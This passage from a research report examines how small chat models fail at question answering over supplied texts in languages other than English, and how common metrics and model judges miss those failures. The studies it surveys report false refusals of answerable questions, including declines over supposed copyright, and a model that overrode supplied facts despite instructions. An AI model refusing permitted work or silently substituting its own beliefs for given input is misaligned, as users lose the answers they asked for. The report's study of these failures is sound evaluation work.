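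A person has to judge whether an answer has drifted off topic, but a program can narrow down which outputs to read by measuring how many words each shares with the article. Only one of the twelve words in the salmon sentence, "i" ("in"), appears in the article. The false refusal shares no words with the article, and neither does "On Friday", a correct answer in the wrong language. Low overlap is therefore a sign of a possible failure, but it doesn't identify which failure occurred.

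### What common scores hide

Most question-answering studies score the output against a reference answer. Exact match gives 1 if the two are identical, usually after removing capitals and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. Recall is the share of the reference answer's words that occur in the output, and precision is the share of the output's words that occur in the reference answer. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

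F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The reference answer "På fredag" has two words. If a model writes it and then adds 18 invented words, precision is 2/20, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.18. The table shows the same calculation for other outputs. The row for the copied article assumes a 200-word article that contains the answer once.

| Output | Exact match | Recall | Token F1 | K-Precision |
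|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, "På fredag" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct answer plus 18 invented words | 0 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.10 or more |
| The same output, cut at the first invented question | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy of a 200-word article | 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Wrong day, "På mandag" | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Echo of the instruction and question | 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| False refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
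| Off-topic sentence about salmon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| "On Friday", in English | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Recall gives full marks to the output with invented turns and to the copied article, so it hides both failures. Cutting the output also hides invented turns, though it scores the answer fairly. Exact match and F1 penalise the extra text but can't distinguish it from other errors. F1 rates the wrong day well above the right day followed by an invented turn. It gives the right day with the invented turn almost the same score as the echo, which gets credit only because the instruction contains the word "på". The refusal, the salmon sentence and the English reply all get zero on the first three scores, so an average can't show how common each one is. Entailment scores, like those in *NLEBench+NorGLM*, measure whether one text follows from another, and could also reward a copied article.

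Real results depend just as heavily on which score is used. Adlakha and colleagues compared the chat version of Llama 2 7B with FiD, a much smaller model that they fine-tuned for the task or took ready-made. On Natural Questions, FiD scored 46.57% on exact match and Llama 2 scored 0.64%, but Llama 2 led on recall, 59.28% to 54.45%. Human reviewers then checked 1,200 responses from four models, including Llama 2. Exact match credited only 22% of the answers the reviewers considered correct. Recall correlated with their judgments at 0.60, compared with 0.47 for F1 and 0.27 for exact match.

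One English-language test gave small chat models, among others, supplied passages and no worked examples. Of 448 correct answers with an F1 of 0.3 or less, 61% were just more elaborate than the reference, which is a good reason to score answers by recall. The result doesn't show that the rest of the output was free of these failures. The prompts ended with "Question:" and "Answer:" labels, a layout that can lead a model to write another question. The researchers judged correctness only on the part of a response that addressed the question, and none of their categories covered invented turns, so an invented question after a correct answer would probably have gone uncounted.

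Scoring is harder in languages such as Kazakh, which attach strings of endings to words. Yeshpanov, Efimov and colleagues (2024) put 1,927 Kazakh questions from their *KazQAD* dataset to GPT-3.5, a larger closed model, without supplying a passage. They reduced each word to its dictionary form before scoring. The prompt asked for a short answer, but they expected long ones, so they measured recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer. Only 173 answers (9%) had a recall of 0.5 or more, including 86 (4.5%) with a recall of 1.

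Those percentages don't show how many replies contained extra questions or an echo. A correct answer could also get a low recall. The researchers found replies that gave "Перестройка", the Russian name of Gorbachev's reforms, where the reference had the Kazakh term, and others that used the wrong Cyrillic letter in a name. If a question had several reference answers, the researchers joined them, so a reply that gave just one could score lower. But a threshold of 0.5 would accept "På mandag" in the Norwegian example. The answers in the KazQAD test set average 1.9 words and the passages 107, so a model that was given a passage and copied it all out would typically get a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.04.

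A stricter form of recall requires the whole reference answer to appear in the output as one string. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) used it to score models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on short factual questions, asked without passages, in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. In a manual check of 750 responses, the rule was right in more than 95% of cases in English and more than 88% in the other languages, so some comparisons between languages will partly reflect the scoring. String matching can also be too generous. If a question asks when a road reopens and the reference answer is "på fredag" ("on Friday"), the rule would also accept "på fredager" ("on Fridays"), which would be a strange answer.

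### Published categories

Sorting outputs into categories avoids some of these problems if the categories fit. In *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models*, Leng, Havens and colleagues (2024) gave 20 models, most of them large, retrieved English documents in prompts of 2,000 to 128,000 tokens, or more where a model allowed it. The researchers read samples of the failures and defined eight categories: repeated content, random content, failure to follow the instruction, an empty response, a wrong answer, a refusal, a task blocked by the provider's filter, and "others". GPT-4o then assigned the failures to these categories.

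The categories captured differences between models. At longer prompt lengths, Mixtral-8x7B often repeated the Chinese character for "dream", DBRX summarised the documents instead of answering, and Claude 3 Sonnet declined to answer because of supposed copyright problems. But none of the categories covered invented turns or echoes. GPT-4o received only the question, the expected answer and the model's answer, so it could have recognised a copied question but not a copied instruction. It also received only answers that had failed the first check, so a correct answer followed by an invented question might have passed that check and never been sorted.

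Leng and colleagues' "refusal" category includes both safety refusals and statements that the documents don't contain the answer, which may be correct. GPT-4o couldn't tell them apart because it didn't have the documents. Leng and colleagues also excluded blocked tasks from the accuracy scores. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored above 85% on Natural Questions with prompts of 2 million tokens, but only on the questions that Google's filter didn't block.

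The HAD taxonomy has the opposite strengths, with detailed categories for content but, as mentioned earlier, none for refusals.

| Failure | Closest category in Leng and colleagues | Closest category in Xu and colleagues (HAD) |
|---|---|---|
| Invented turn after a correct answer | None, if the answer passes | Baseless information |
| Prompt echo | Failure to follow the instruction | Task type inconsistency |
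| False refusal | Refusal | None |
| Off-topic drift | Random content | Task type inconsistency |
| Wrong-language reply | Failure to follow the instruction | Task requirement inconsistency |

These matches are open to interpretation, since an echo that repeats itself could also count as "structural incoherence" in HAD, which covers redundant and disjointed text. Xu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter detector that chose the right category for 83.05% of their test items and distinguished hallucinations from correct outputs for 89.10%. They made the faulty outputs by asking GPT-4o to insert a particular kind of error into a correct one. Few of these errors are likely to resemble the output of a model that has failed to stop, so the detector's accuracy on invented turns is unknown. For these failures, Manev's separate tags for extra text and wrong language seem more useful than a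 single label.

### Labels that leave failures unmarked

Some detectors are trained on labelled answers. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina et al., 2025) introduces PsiloQA, a large set of such answers in 14 languages. It is more relevant here than most such datasets because nearly all its answers come from open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. GPT-4o wrote questions and reference answers from Wikipedia passages. The smaller models then answered the questions without seeing the passages, which made mistakes more likely. GPT-4o compared each answer with the passage and tagged the parts that were wrong.

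Under the instructions, GPT-4o was to copy an answer without tags if it was a refusal, or if it contained nothing relevant to the question and didn't contradict the passage. The salmon sentence is irrelevant and contradicts nothing in the passage, so GPT-4o should have left it untagged, like a correct answer. A prompt echo would probably go untagged too, because a repeated question contradicts nothing. An invented turn might or might not be tagged, because the instructions call for tags on new information related to the topic of the question, and the number of workers is only loosely related to the reopening date.

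Rykov and colleagues then used another model to filter out refusals and incomplete or subjective questions. This makes sense for a dataset about false facts, but a detector trained on it has little chance to learn to recognize refusals and may learn to treat drift and echoes as acceptable. Its test score wouldn't reveal the problem, because the test labels follow the same instructions. The best detector's overlap with GPT-4o's tags, measured as the number of characters both marked divided by the number either marked, ranged from 49% in Czech to 77% in Persian.

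The tags' quality is also less certain outside English. Three people checked 100 answers, all in English, and their combined tags overlapped 71% with GPT-4o's. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o's ability varies between languages. But a detector trained on PsiloQA transferred well to a separate multilingual dataset, which suggests that the tags are useful for false facts in other languages.

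Datta and colleagues define hallucination in almost the opposite way from PsiloQA. On their factual questions, they count any response that lacks the reference answer as a hallucination. A refusal or a correct answer in English could therefore count, but a correct answer followed by an invented question would not. They found that moving from English to languages with less training data reduced the detectors' accuracy much less than the models' own accuracy. This is encouraging, but "hallucination" covers different outputs in their results and in PsiloQA.

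### How well model judges work outside English

Many studies now ask a language model to judge outputs, and these judges are most useful for detecting off-topic drift. In English, they can be fairly reliable. The judge that Leng and colleagues used to mark answers agreed with people 88.1% of the time on similar data, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

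Results for LLM judges are weaker in languages other than English. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) measured whether judges gave the same verdict on the same item in different languages. GPT-4o was the most consistent, but its kappa was only 0.54 for yes-or-no judgments of summaries and 0.32 for grades on XQuAD, a set of questions about supplied passages. Across 25 languages, the judges' average kappa was about 0.3, and consistency was particularly poor in languages with few resources. Aya Expanse, a model trained specifically on multilingual data, was not clearly more consistent.

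A judge can make the same mistake in every language, so checking that its verdicts are consistent across languages is no substitute for checking them against people's judgments. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) measured both accuracy and consistency. On Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test with passages, its untrained judge was right 62.53% of the time, with a kappa of 0.20 for consistency across languages. On MMLU-ProX, a set of exam questions, it was much more consistent (0.55) but less accurate (56.18%).

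Small judge models also grade less reliably in some languages than in others. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, asked models to grade responses in English, Spanish and Basque. Without fine-tuning, the average correlation with the reference grades was 0.60 in English, 0.47 in Spanish and 0.57 in Basque. One 8-billion-parameter model with extra training in Basque reached 0.75 in Basque but only 0.27 in Spanish. Fine-tuning on similar grading data raised the same model above 0.8 in all three languages. When such data wasn't available, large models without fine-tuning did better. Leaving the grading instructions in English also worked better than translating them. The reference grades were the target grades GPT-4o used when writing the responses, so these figures don't directly measure agreement with people.

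Researchers often don't check whether their model judge works. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used model judges on multilingual or low-resource tasks. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with people or reference labels in at least one language, though sometimes only in English, where a check is least needed. Ten of the 33 papers relied entirely on GPT models. The survey also cites a nine-language study in which GPT-4 tended to give higher scores when people disagreed, especially in languages with fewer resources or a non-Latin script. If the same bias affects judgments of relevance, a judge would undercount drift in the languages where drift may be most common.

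Recognizing that an answer is about the wrong subject, such as salmon instead of a road, is probably easier than grading an essay, so these results may understate the judge's accuracy on this task. But that needs to be checked for each new language. A speaker can label a few hundred outputs, including some that the simple rules didn't flag, and compare the labels with the judge's. The other failures rarely need a judge, because a program can find most of them by searching the text.

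### What a study should report

A reader can interpret a failure rate, or try to reproduce it, if the study provides five things:

- The raw output, saved before any cutting or cleaning and with special tokens left in. Many programs remove these tokens by default, and with them the evidence of whether the model tried to stop.
- The exact text the model received, including the system prompt and the markers that the chat template added.
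- The decoding settings, including the length limit and any penalty on repetition. Adlakha and colleagues sampled with a fairly high level of randomness and mostly allowed 500 new tokens, while Leng and colleagues turned randomness off and allowed 1,024. The same model could invent turns at different rates under these settings.
- The stop rule, meaning the tokens and strings that end generation, with the number of responses that ended at each of them and the number that hit the length limit.
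- The rate of each failure in each language as a share of all items, with more than one label allowed per response.

Studies often leave out responses with no readable answer, which can raise the reported accuracy. Suppose a model gets 120 of 200 questions right and gives no readable answer to 40. Its accuracy is 60% over all questions but 75% if those 40 are left out. This choice also affects results on UrduMMLU, an Urdu benchmark. Small samples add uncertainty too. If 5 of 100 responses contain an invented turn, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to 11%, so a second model with 8 such responses in 100 may be no worse.

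## Studies that give the model a text to answer from

Several studies meet most or all of this report's conditions: a small chat model, a supplied text, no worked examples, and a language other than English. The researchers mostly published scores rather than counts of failures, so readers often have to infer what the models wrote.

### Questions about Norwegian news

*NLEBench+NorGLM* includes a task very similar to the road example, with 2,755 questions about 467 Norwegian news articles. The articles average 436 words, the questions 9 and the reference answers 16. Each model received the article and the question without worked examples. The researchers tried several prompt templates and reported the best results, so a user with one ordinary prompt may get worse answers.

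The two small models are NorGPT-3B, which the researchers trained from scratch on Norwegian and related languages, and NB-GPT-J-6B, an English model with further training in Norwegian. They also tested their larger NorGPT-23B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The three Norwegian models are chat models only in a loose sense, because before the test the researchers fine-tuned them on news summaries and casual conversation, both machine-translated from English, but not on answering questions about a document.

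| Model | ROUGE-1 | Entailment score |
|---|---|---|
| NorGPT-3B | 7.55 | 73.65 |
| NB-GPT-J-6B | 7.16 | 79.56 |
| NorGPT-23B | 11.57 | 76.60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.25 | 83.25 |

The table covers the "contain" subset, in which the questions and answers include the content of the article's summary. ROUGE-1 measures how many words an output shares with the reference answer. The entailment score measures how often a classifier labels the output consistent with the article. GPT-3.5 scored about seven times as high as NorGPT-3B on ROUGE-1, but less than 10 points higher on entailment.

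The entailment score barely separates the models because an output can follow from the article without answering the question. "The municipality is closing Strandveien from Monday" follows from the Bodø article, but it doesn't answer someone who asks when the road reopens. The Norwegian models had been trained to summarise news, so they may often have written something the article supports that didn't answer the question. The classifier may also count too many outputs as entailed, since its training data was machine-translated from English.

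Small differences in the entailment score mean little. The percentages for NorGPT-3B, NorGPT-23B and GPT-3.5 are consistent with 299, 311 and 338 accepted answers on a subset of 406 questions. The 12-answer gap between the two NorGPT models could easily be due to chance.

The researchers suspect that the annotators' use of GPT-4 raised the ROUGE-1 score of GPT-3.5, a closely related model. Long outputs also affect ROUGE-1 by lowering the score. If it is calculated like token F1, as it usually is, a complete 16-word answer followed by about 400 unrelated words would score roughly 7.5. So NorGPT-3B either wrote extremely long outputs or, more likely, often failed to give the answer. It is impossible to tell from the score whether the model invented questions, made small talk or changed the subject.

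Asking the models to summarise the article before answering the question raised ROUGE-1 slightly, to 9.15 for NorGPT-3B and 14.45 for NorGPT-23B, and made almost no difference for GPT-3.5.

The same study also shows the risk of relying on scores alone. NorLlama-3B, a sister model, had the lowest toxicity scores of the Norwegian models, but when the researchers read its outputs, many turned out to be meaningless characters or words.

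Newer Norwegian models have had more suitable training. In *NorwAI's Large Language Models*, Gulla, Liu and Zhang (2026) describe fine-tuning NorwAI-Mistral-7B-instruct, a chat model released in 2024, on nearly 5,000 instructions written by Norwegian-speaking students. Most asked for a written answer to a question, but only 351 were reading comprehension tasks. The training prompts ended with the label "Answer:" and had no markers for the speakers' turns, so a prompt in another model's chat template wouldn't match the format it was trained on. Gulla and colleagues also advise developers of interactive applications to consider stopping criteria to prevent overly long outputs. This is ordinary advice for any language model, but it suggests that users shouldn't count on the model to stop by itself.

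### When the text lacks the answer

A model may make up an answer when the text it is given doesn't contain one. *Knowing When You Don't Know* (Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could recognise when the answer was missing, in 18 languages. Its dataset, NoMIRACL, pairs questions with up to ten Wikipedia passages in the same language. Native speakers judged whether each passage was relevant. The prompt had English instructions and no worked examples, and asked the model to reply "Yes, answer is present" or "I don't know". For each language, the test used up to 250 questions with relevant passages and up to 250 without.

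The results for Mistral-7B-Instruct meet all four conditions, though the model only had to say whether an answer was present, not give it. The table shows the results for some of the 18 languages and the average for all of them.

| Language | "I don't know" when no passage has the answer | "I don't know" when a passage has it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 82.8% | 28.0% | 54.8 points |
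| English | 57.2% | 8.0% | 49.2 points |
| German | 61.8% | 21.6% | 40.2 points |
| Swahili | 85.2% | 57.6% | 27.6 points |
| Telugu | 26.0% | 17.6% | 8.4 points |
| Average of 18 | 60.0% | 25.5% | 34.5 points |

A model that made no mistakes would have a difference of 100 points. In Telugu, Mistral barely distinguished passages with an answer from passages without one, and it usually responded that an answer was present. In Swahili, it usually declined, even when a passage contained the answer. English had the lowest rate of mistaken declines of the 18 languages, but Spanish had a larger difference.

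Thakur and colleagues noticed that models made fewer unfounded claims in Swahili and Yoruba than in other languages. They suggest that the smaller Wikipedias in these languages supply passages that are more obviously irrelevant. That may be part of the reason, but Mistral also often declined to answer in Swahili when the answer was in the text, which suggests that it was more inclined to say "I don't know" in general.

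Attempts to correct one error tended to increase the other. Repeating the instructions at the end of the prompt reduced Mistral's mistaken declines from 25.5% to 10.3% but raised its unfounded claims from 40.0% to 55.9%. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on other NoMIRACL questions had a similar effect on average. It also made the model erratic, so that it always answered yes in Arabic and gave "I don't know" very often in Bengali.

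*M2QA* comes closer to measuring confabulation, because the model had to write an answer. It contains 13,500 questions that native speakers wrote in German, Turkish and Chinese about news, product reviews and fiction originally written in those languages. Of these questions, 40% have no answer in the passage. For each unanswerable question, the writer also marked a phrase in the passage that looked like a plausible answer, to make the test hard. The table shows the share of unanswerable news questions for which each model gave the required reply, "unanswerable", when the prompt included no worked examples.

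| Model | German | Turkish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B (larger) | 12.83% | 4.83% | 14.67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.33% | 26.50% | 26.83% |
| Aya 23 8B | 74.00% | 54.33% | 47.33% |

Llama 3 8B thus wrote something else for roughly 70% to 74% of these questions. That is an upper limit on its rate of confabulation, since the model may have copied an irrelevant phrase from the passage in some replies, like "Monday" for the date the road reopens, and in others written "unanswerable" in a longer sentence that the scoring program didn't recognise.

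Aya 23, a model trained for 23 languages, did much better at the same size. It was about as good as Llama 3 at answerable news questions in German (F1 scores of 55.30 and 55.41, respectively) and Turkish (52.59 and 53.91), so its advantage didn't come just from declining everything. A small model can evidently decline to answer when the text doesn't contain the answer, although Aya 23 still answered such questions about half the time in Chinese.

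### Repeated instructions and surplus text

Thakur and colleagues also sorted the outputs of ten models by what they contained, including whether they repeated the question or the instruction. The results show how often the models echoed the prompt when given passages but no worked examples, though only in English.

| Model | Repeats when no passage has the answer | Repeats when a passage has it |
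|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 30.8% | 24.8% |
| Llama 2 13B (larger) | 64.8% | 48.8% |
| Llama 2 70B (larger) | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Orca-2 7B | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The researchers sorted only English outputs, so these figures don't show whether echoing is more or less common in other languages. Echoing can, however, be frequent even in the language a model handles best, as it was here. Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since the 13B model repeated text about twice as often as the 7B model, and the 70B model almost never did. Orca-2 7B is Microsoft's further-trained version of Llama 2 7B, so its low rate suggests that the chat training, or the way each model received its prompt, mattered more than the base model.

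The output limit may make these echoes look worse than they were. The models could write at most 50 tokens, and the instruction was nearly that long, so a model that began by restating the task could have been cut off before it answered. In that case, a user with a higher limit would get the answer after an irritating preamble.

Models may also have echoed the prompt in the other languages without affecting the published error rates. Thakur and colleagues marked an output as invalid if it matched neither permitted reply, and they calculated both error rates from valid replies only. A model that echoed the prompt in half its Thai responses could therefore have a normal-looking error rate in Thai.

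The evidence on surplus text in other languages is a description without counts. *M2QA* reports that Llama 2 13B, when given no worked examples, often wrote long responses that mixed English with the language of the passage. This was less noticeable in German than in Turkish or Chinese. Everything in the prompt except the passage and the question was in English, which may have encouraged the mixing. The instruction to give a single name or number and not a sentence appeared both before the passage and after the question.

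Besides adding introductory phrases, the Llama models sometimes quoted the passage to support an answer. The researchers tried to remove both before scoring by keeping only the text after a particular punctuation mark and using line breaks to cut off the quotation. These rules would also delete an invented question on a new line.

The F1 scores fit this description, but scoring problems exaggerate the differences between languages. On answerable news questions, Llama 2 scored 39.33 in German, 22.27 in Turkish and 10.86 in Chinese. The standard scoring program separates words at spaces, which Chinese doesn't normally use. With a program that could find Chinese word boundaries, the Chinese score rose to 28.97, above the Turkish one.

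Llama 2 scored higher with five worked examples than with none when the researchers presented them as earlier turns of the conversation. When they put the examples in a single user message, its scores fell close to zero. They don't describe what the model wrote in that case. It may have invented further turns, because a long block of passages, questions and answers resembles the exercise sheets that lead base models to continue the pattern.

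The researchers also manually reviewed a sample of 50 German questions on which all four of their GPT-3.5 setups had scored badly, though GPT-3.5 is closed and larger than the models this report covers. The model was wrong in 58% of cases and had answered correctly in its own words in 14%. The other 28% involved inconsistent annotations, several plausible answers or a fault in the metric. The researchers had no category for echoes, invented turns or refusals.

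### Questions in languages the model barely knows

*Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the same 1,190 questions in English and 11 other languages. Only the language of the question changed. The passage was always in English, and the model had to copy its answer from it in English. The main tests gave the model two worked examples.

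The researchers used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to separate ordinary wrong answers from gibberish, refusals and blank responses. The results for Llama 2 7B Chat depended heavily on the language.

| Language of the question | Gibberish | Refusal | Blank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.41% | 0.77% | 0.00% | 6.18% |
| Russian | 8.74% | 0.19% | 0.00% | 8.93% |
| German | 8.78% | 0.61% | 0.20% | 9.59% |
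| Turkish | 20.64% | 0.59% | 0.15% | 21.38% |
| Vietnamese | 3.98% | 18.31% | 0.16% | 22.45% |
| Greek | 45.03% | 1.70% | 0.00% | 46.73% |
| Arabic | 55.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 55.46% |
| Hindi | 60.21% | 0.12% | 0.00% | 60.33% |
| Thai | 6.37% | 56.42% | 0.10% | 62.89% |

These are percentages of the wrong answers, not of all answers, but the smallest figures make it possible to estimate shares of all answers. In Thai, 0.10% of the wrong answers were blank. With only 1,190 questions, that must be a single blank output, so about 950 to 1,050 answers were wrong. Failed outputs therefore made up about half of all Thai answers. The same reasoning gives a little over 40% for Hindi. In English, failed outputs made up at most about 6% of all answers.

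The four languages with the highest rates, Thai, Hindi, Arabic and Greek, are all missing from Touvron and colleagues' list of languages in Llama 2's pretraining data. Turkish is missing too, but its rate was far lower, perhaps because it uses the Latin alphabet. Since the passage was always in English, the model's trouble must have come from the question or the accompanying examples. The results don't explain why the model mostly refused in Thai and mostly wrote gibberish in Hindi.

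The "gibberish" category combines prompt echoes with irrelevant and nonsensical text. The instructions to the Qwen model gave "{Your Answer}" as an example of gibberish, and that string is a placeholder from the reply format in the prompt, "Answer: {Your Answer}". The "refusal" category includes any statement that the model can't answer, so the Thai refusals may have been admissions that the model didn't understand the question rather than misplaced safety warnings.

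Newer small models had far fewer of these problems. Failed outputs made up at most 6.5% of wrong answers in any of the languages for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and at most 3.8% for Gemma 2 9B. The Llama models improved with almost no increase in size.

Gao and colleagues counted wrong-language replies separately. The correct answers were in English, so the error was to reply in the language of the question. This was rare in most small chat models. Mistral 7B Instruct had one of the higher rates, making this error in 12.79% of its wrong answers to Vietnamese questions. These results don't measure the more usual complaint, that a model replies in English to a question in another language, such as Norwegian.

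The researchers also ran tests without worked examples, including some with the passage, question and answer all in the same language. When run on small chat models, these tests meet all four conditions, but the researchers published only the scores.

| Model | English F1 | German F1 | Hindi F1 | Thai F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 56.83 | 40.12 | 13.62 | 10.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 64.47 | 51.95 | 52.86 | 56.89 |
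| Gemma 2 9B | 76.80 | 68.38 | 67.91 | 73.71 |

The same gibberish and refusals probably explain part of Llama 2's low Hindi and Thai scores. The passages were now in those languages too, so the model may also have understood less of the text. Extra words in an answer also lower F1, and models add them in familiar languages too. Mistral 7B Instruct's answers matched exactly on only 3.19% of the English questions, while its F1 was 35.19. With two worked examples, its F1 rose to 62.01.

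Gao and colleagues also estimated which part of the passage most influenced each output. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it was the part containing the correct answer in 93.75% of English cases and 86.66% of cases with questions in other languages. If this method is reliable, the model usually finds the right part of the text, and many of its poor answers result from mistakes it makes after that.

### Copying the input and overruling it

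Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, tested nine much newer open-weight models on a related task. The models had to turn short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into natural sentences in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian, a minority language of eastern Germany with about 25,000 speakers. They received no question or article, so the study shows how models treat supplied information but not how they answer questions from it.

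A larger model, Kimi K3, judged the outputs. One of its error categories covered both outputs in the wrong language and outputs that copied the input unchanged. About 23% of outputs from the three smallest models (Gemma 4 E2B, Tiny Aya 3.35B and Qwen3 1.7B) fell into this category, compared with below 1% for the two models with more than 100 billion parameters.

Most of these errors were probably in Upper Sorbian, which accounted for a quarter of the outputs. The smallest models averaged 1.43 out of 5 for faithfulness in that language, compared with 4.70 in English and about 4.45 in Czech and Slovak. The judge lowered this score when an output was in the wrong language or copied the input, so a 1 doesn't necessarily mean that the model invented facts. The Czech and Slovak scores are encouraging for people who use models this small in medium-sized languages.

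A second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, found nearly the same rates of wrong language and copying. The two judges disagreed much more about unsupported information. Among inputs that the smallest models had themselves classified as true, Kimi found it in 3.6% of outputs and DeepSeek in 13.0%. Kimi agreed better with human ratings overall, but the gap is a reason to treat any single estimate of unsupported information with caution.

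Kochelka and colleagues also changed some of the facts to see whether models would follow the input or their own memory. The prompt told Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, to use only the supplied facts and keep every value exactly as given. When it received 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, it still wrote 1620, the real date. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because he hadn't been born yet.

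Answering from an article carries the same risk. If the article contains an error, or reports something that has changed since the model was trained, the model may answer from its training data instead. The reader would get a fluent, plausible answer that isn't in the text. Some people might prefer a model that corrects mistakes, but they would still want to know when it had done so.

This seems to be uncommon. The average faithfulness score was only 0.05 points lower on the five-point scale for false facts than for true ones. The smallest models may also have memorized few of the facts. They correctly classified inputs as true, false or fictional 33% to 36% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Explicitly instructing the models to treat the input as authoritative barely changed their average score.

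### Which failures the studies counted

The table lists the most useful figure for each failure and how the task it was measured on differs from answering a question about a non-English article without worked examples.

| Failure | Most useful figure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Invented answers | At most 70% to 74% of Llama 3 8B's replies to unanswerable news questions (*M2QA*) | Includes real but irrelevant phrases from the passage |
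| Prompt echo | 25% to 31% of Llama 2 7B's outputs (Thakur and colleagues) | English only, with yes-or-no replies |
| Refusal of any kind | Nearly half of Llama 2 7B's replies to Thai questions (Gao and colleagues) | English passages, two worked examples, reasons unknown |
| Off-topic drift | Part of the gibberish in about 40% of Llama 2 7B's replies to Hindi questions (Gao and colleagues) | Same design, and mixed with echoes and nonsense |
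| Wrong-language reply | Part of the 23% error rate of three very small models (Kochelka and colleagues) | No question or article, and mixed with copied input |
| Invented turns | None | No separate count |

Only the figure for invented answers comes from a test that meets all four conditions. Llama 2, released in 2023, had the two highest rates of refusal and gibberish, but its successors did much better in the same tests.

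Invented turns may not have been rare, even though these studies give no figure for them. In the Norwegian test, they would have lowered ROUGE-1 like any other surplus text. In *M2QA*, the cleaning rules could have removed them. The 50-token limit in NoMIRACL left little room for them, although it did have a "conversation" category, which covered at most 1.6% of any model's English outputs. Gao and colleagues sorted only wrong answers, and their instructions counted any attempt to answer the question as reasonable, so a model could have attempted an answer and then invented a new question without affecting the results.

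## Benchmarks that count unusable answers

Exam benchmarks are much larger than the tests that supply an article, and a few of them count responses that contain no readable answer. Most supply no article, so they can't show whether a model would contradict or copy one, and multiple-choice tests only require the model to pick from a list. Adding an article could make unusable answers rarer, because the model could copy the answer from it, or more common, because the prompt would be longer. The rates below show which small models can give unusable answers, but they don't predict how often the same models would do so when asked about a news article.

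### The same Urdu questions with two sets of instructions

*URDUMMLU* (Tabassum, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on 26,389 four-option multiple-choice questions in Urdu. The questions come from Pakistani school examinations and exam-preparation websites, and cover 26 subjects, from physics to Urdu literature.

Every model answered all the questions twice without worked examples, once with English instructions and once with Urdu instructions. The questions and options were in Urdu both times. The model had to write exactly two lines, the first giving the letter of the chosen option and the second copying its text. The labels, "Answer key:" and "Answer text:", stayed in English even in the Urdu prompt so that one program could read all the responses. The output limit was 4,096 tokens, far more than two lines need.

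The invalid-output rate is the share of responses that the program couldn't read, that were malformed, or that ended in an error. The table shows it for most of the small models.

| Model | English instructions | Urdu instructions |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ-1.1B | 0.5% | below 0.1% |
| BLOOMZ-1.7B | 2.5% | 24.7% |
| BLOOMZ-3B | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| BLOOMZ-7B | 11.2% | 34.5% |
| Qalb-1.0-8B | 0% | 11.3% |
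| Alif-1.0-8B | 0.6% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0.5% |

BLOOMZ is an older family of multilingual models fine-tuned on a large collection of tasks, and Qalb and Alif are models tuned for Urdu. No other model in the study had a rate of unusable responses above 0.5% with either set of instructions. BLOOMZ-3B's rate of 74.2% amounts to about 19,600 unusable responses.

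The rate of unusable answers also depended on the subject. An earlier version of the paper gave accuracy on readable answers only, while the current one gives accuracy on all questions. Dividing the current figure by the earlier one gives a rough estimate of the share of answers that were readable. With Urdu instructions, BLOOMZ-3B gave unusable responses to about 63% of science and mathematics questions and 87% of humanities questions. BLOOMZ-7B showed the same pattern at lower rates (22% and 43%), but BLOOMZ-1.7B had a higher rate in science and mathematics (40%) than in the humanities (28%). The instructions were the same in every subject, so something about the questions must also have affected whether the models produced a usable answer.

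### What the unusable responses contained

Tabassum and colleagues print five unusable responses, all to prompts with Urdu instructions. Two are prompt echoes. BLOOMZ-1.7B copied the beginning of the question prompt and stopped, and Alif responded to a chemistry question by repeating the system prompt's description of its role as an assistant.

In a third response, BLOOMZ-7B answered a question about Urdu literature by writing "Question:" dozens of times, which the researchers call repetition collapse. The output resembles the start of an invented turn that never got as far as a question. The model may have learned the label in training instead of copying it from the prompt, since the label is in English and the prompt's field labels were in Urdu.

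Qalb was asked a mathematics question about the rows and columns of a matrix. It replied in Urdu that the question was unclear and asked the user to restate it. The researchers group this with refusals, although no safety concern was involved. In conversation, it would be a reasonable reply to a vague question. In the last example, BLOOMZ-3B was given a fill-in-the-blank question about which petroleum fraction serves as jet fuel, and it returned only the blank.

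There is one example of each type but no count of the responses in each, so BLOOMZ-3B's 74.2% could be mostly echoes, mostly blanks, or a mixture.

### How the denominator changes accuracy

As mentioned earlier, leaving out unusable responses can raise the reported accuracy. The two ways of counting are related as follows:

accuracy on all questions = accuracy on readable answers × (1 − invalid-output rate)

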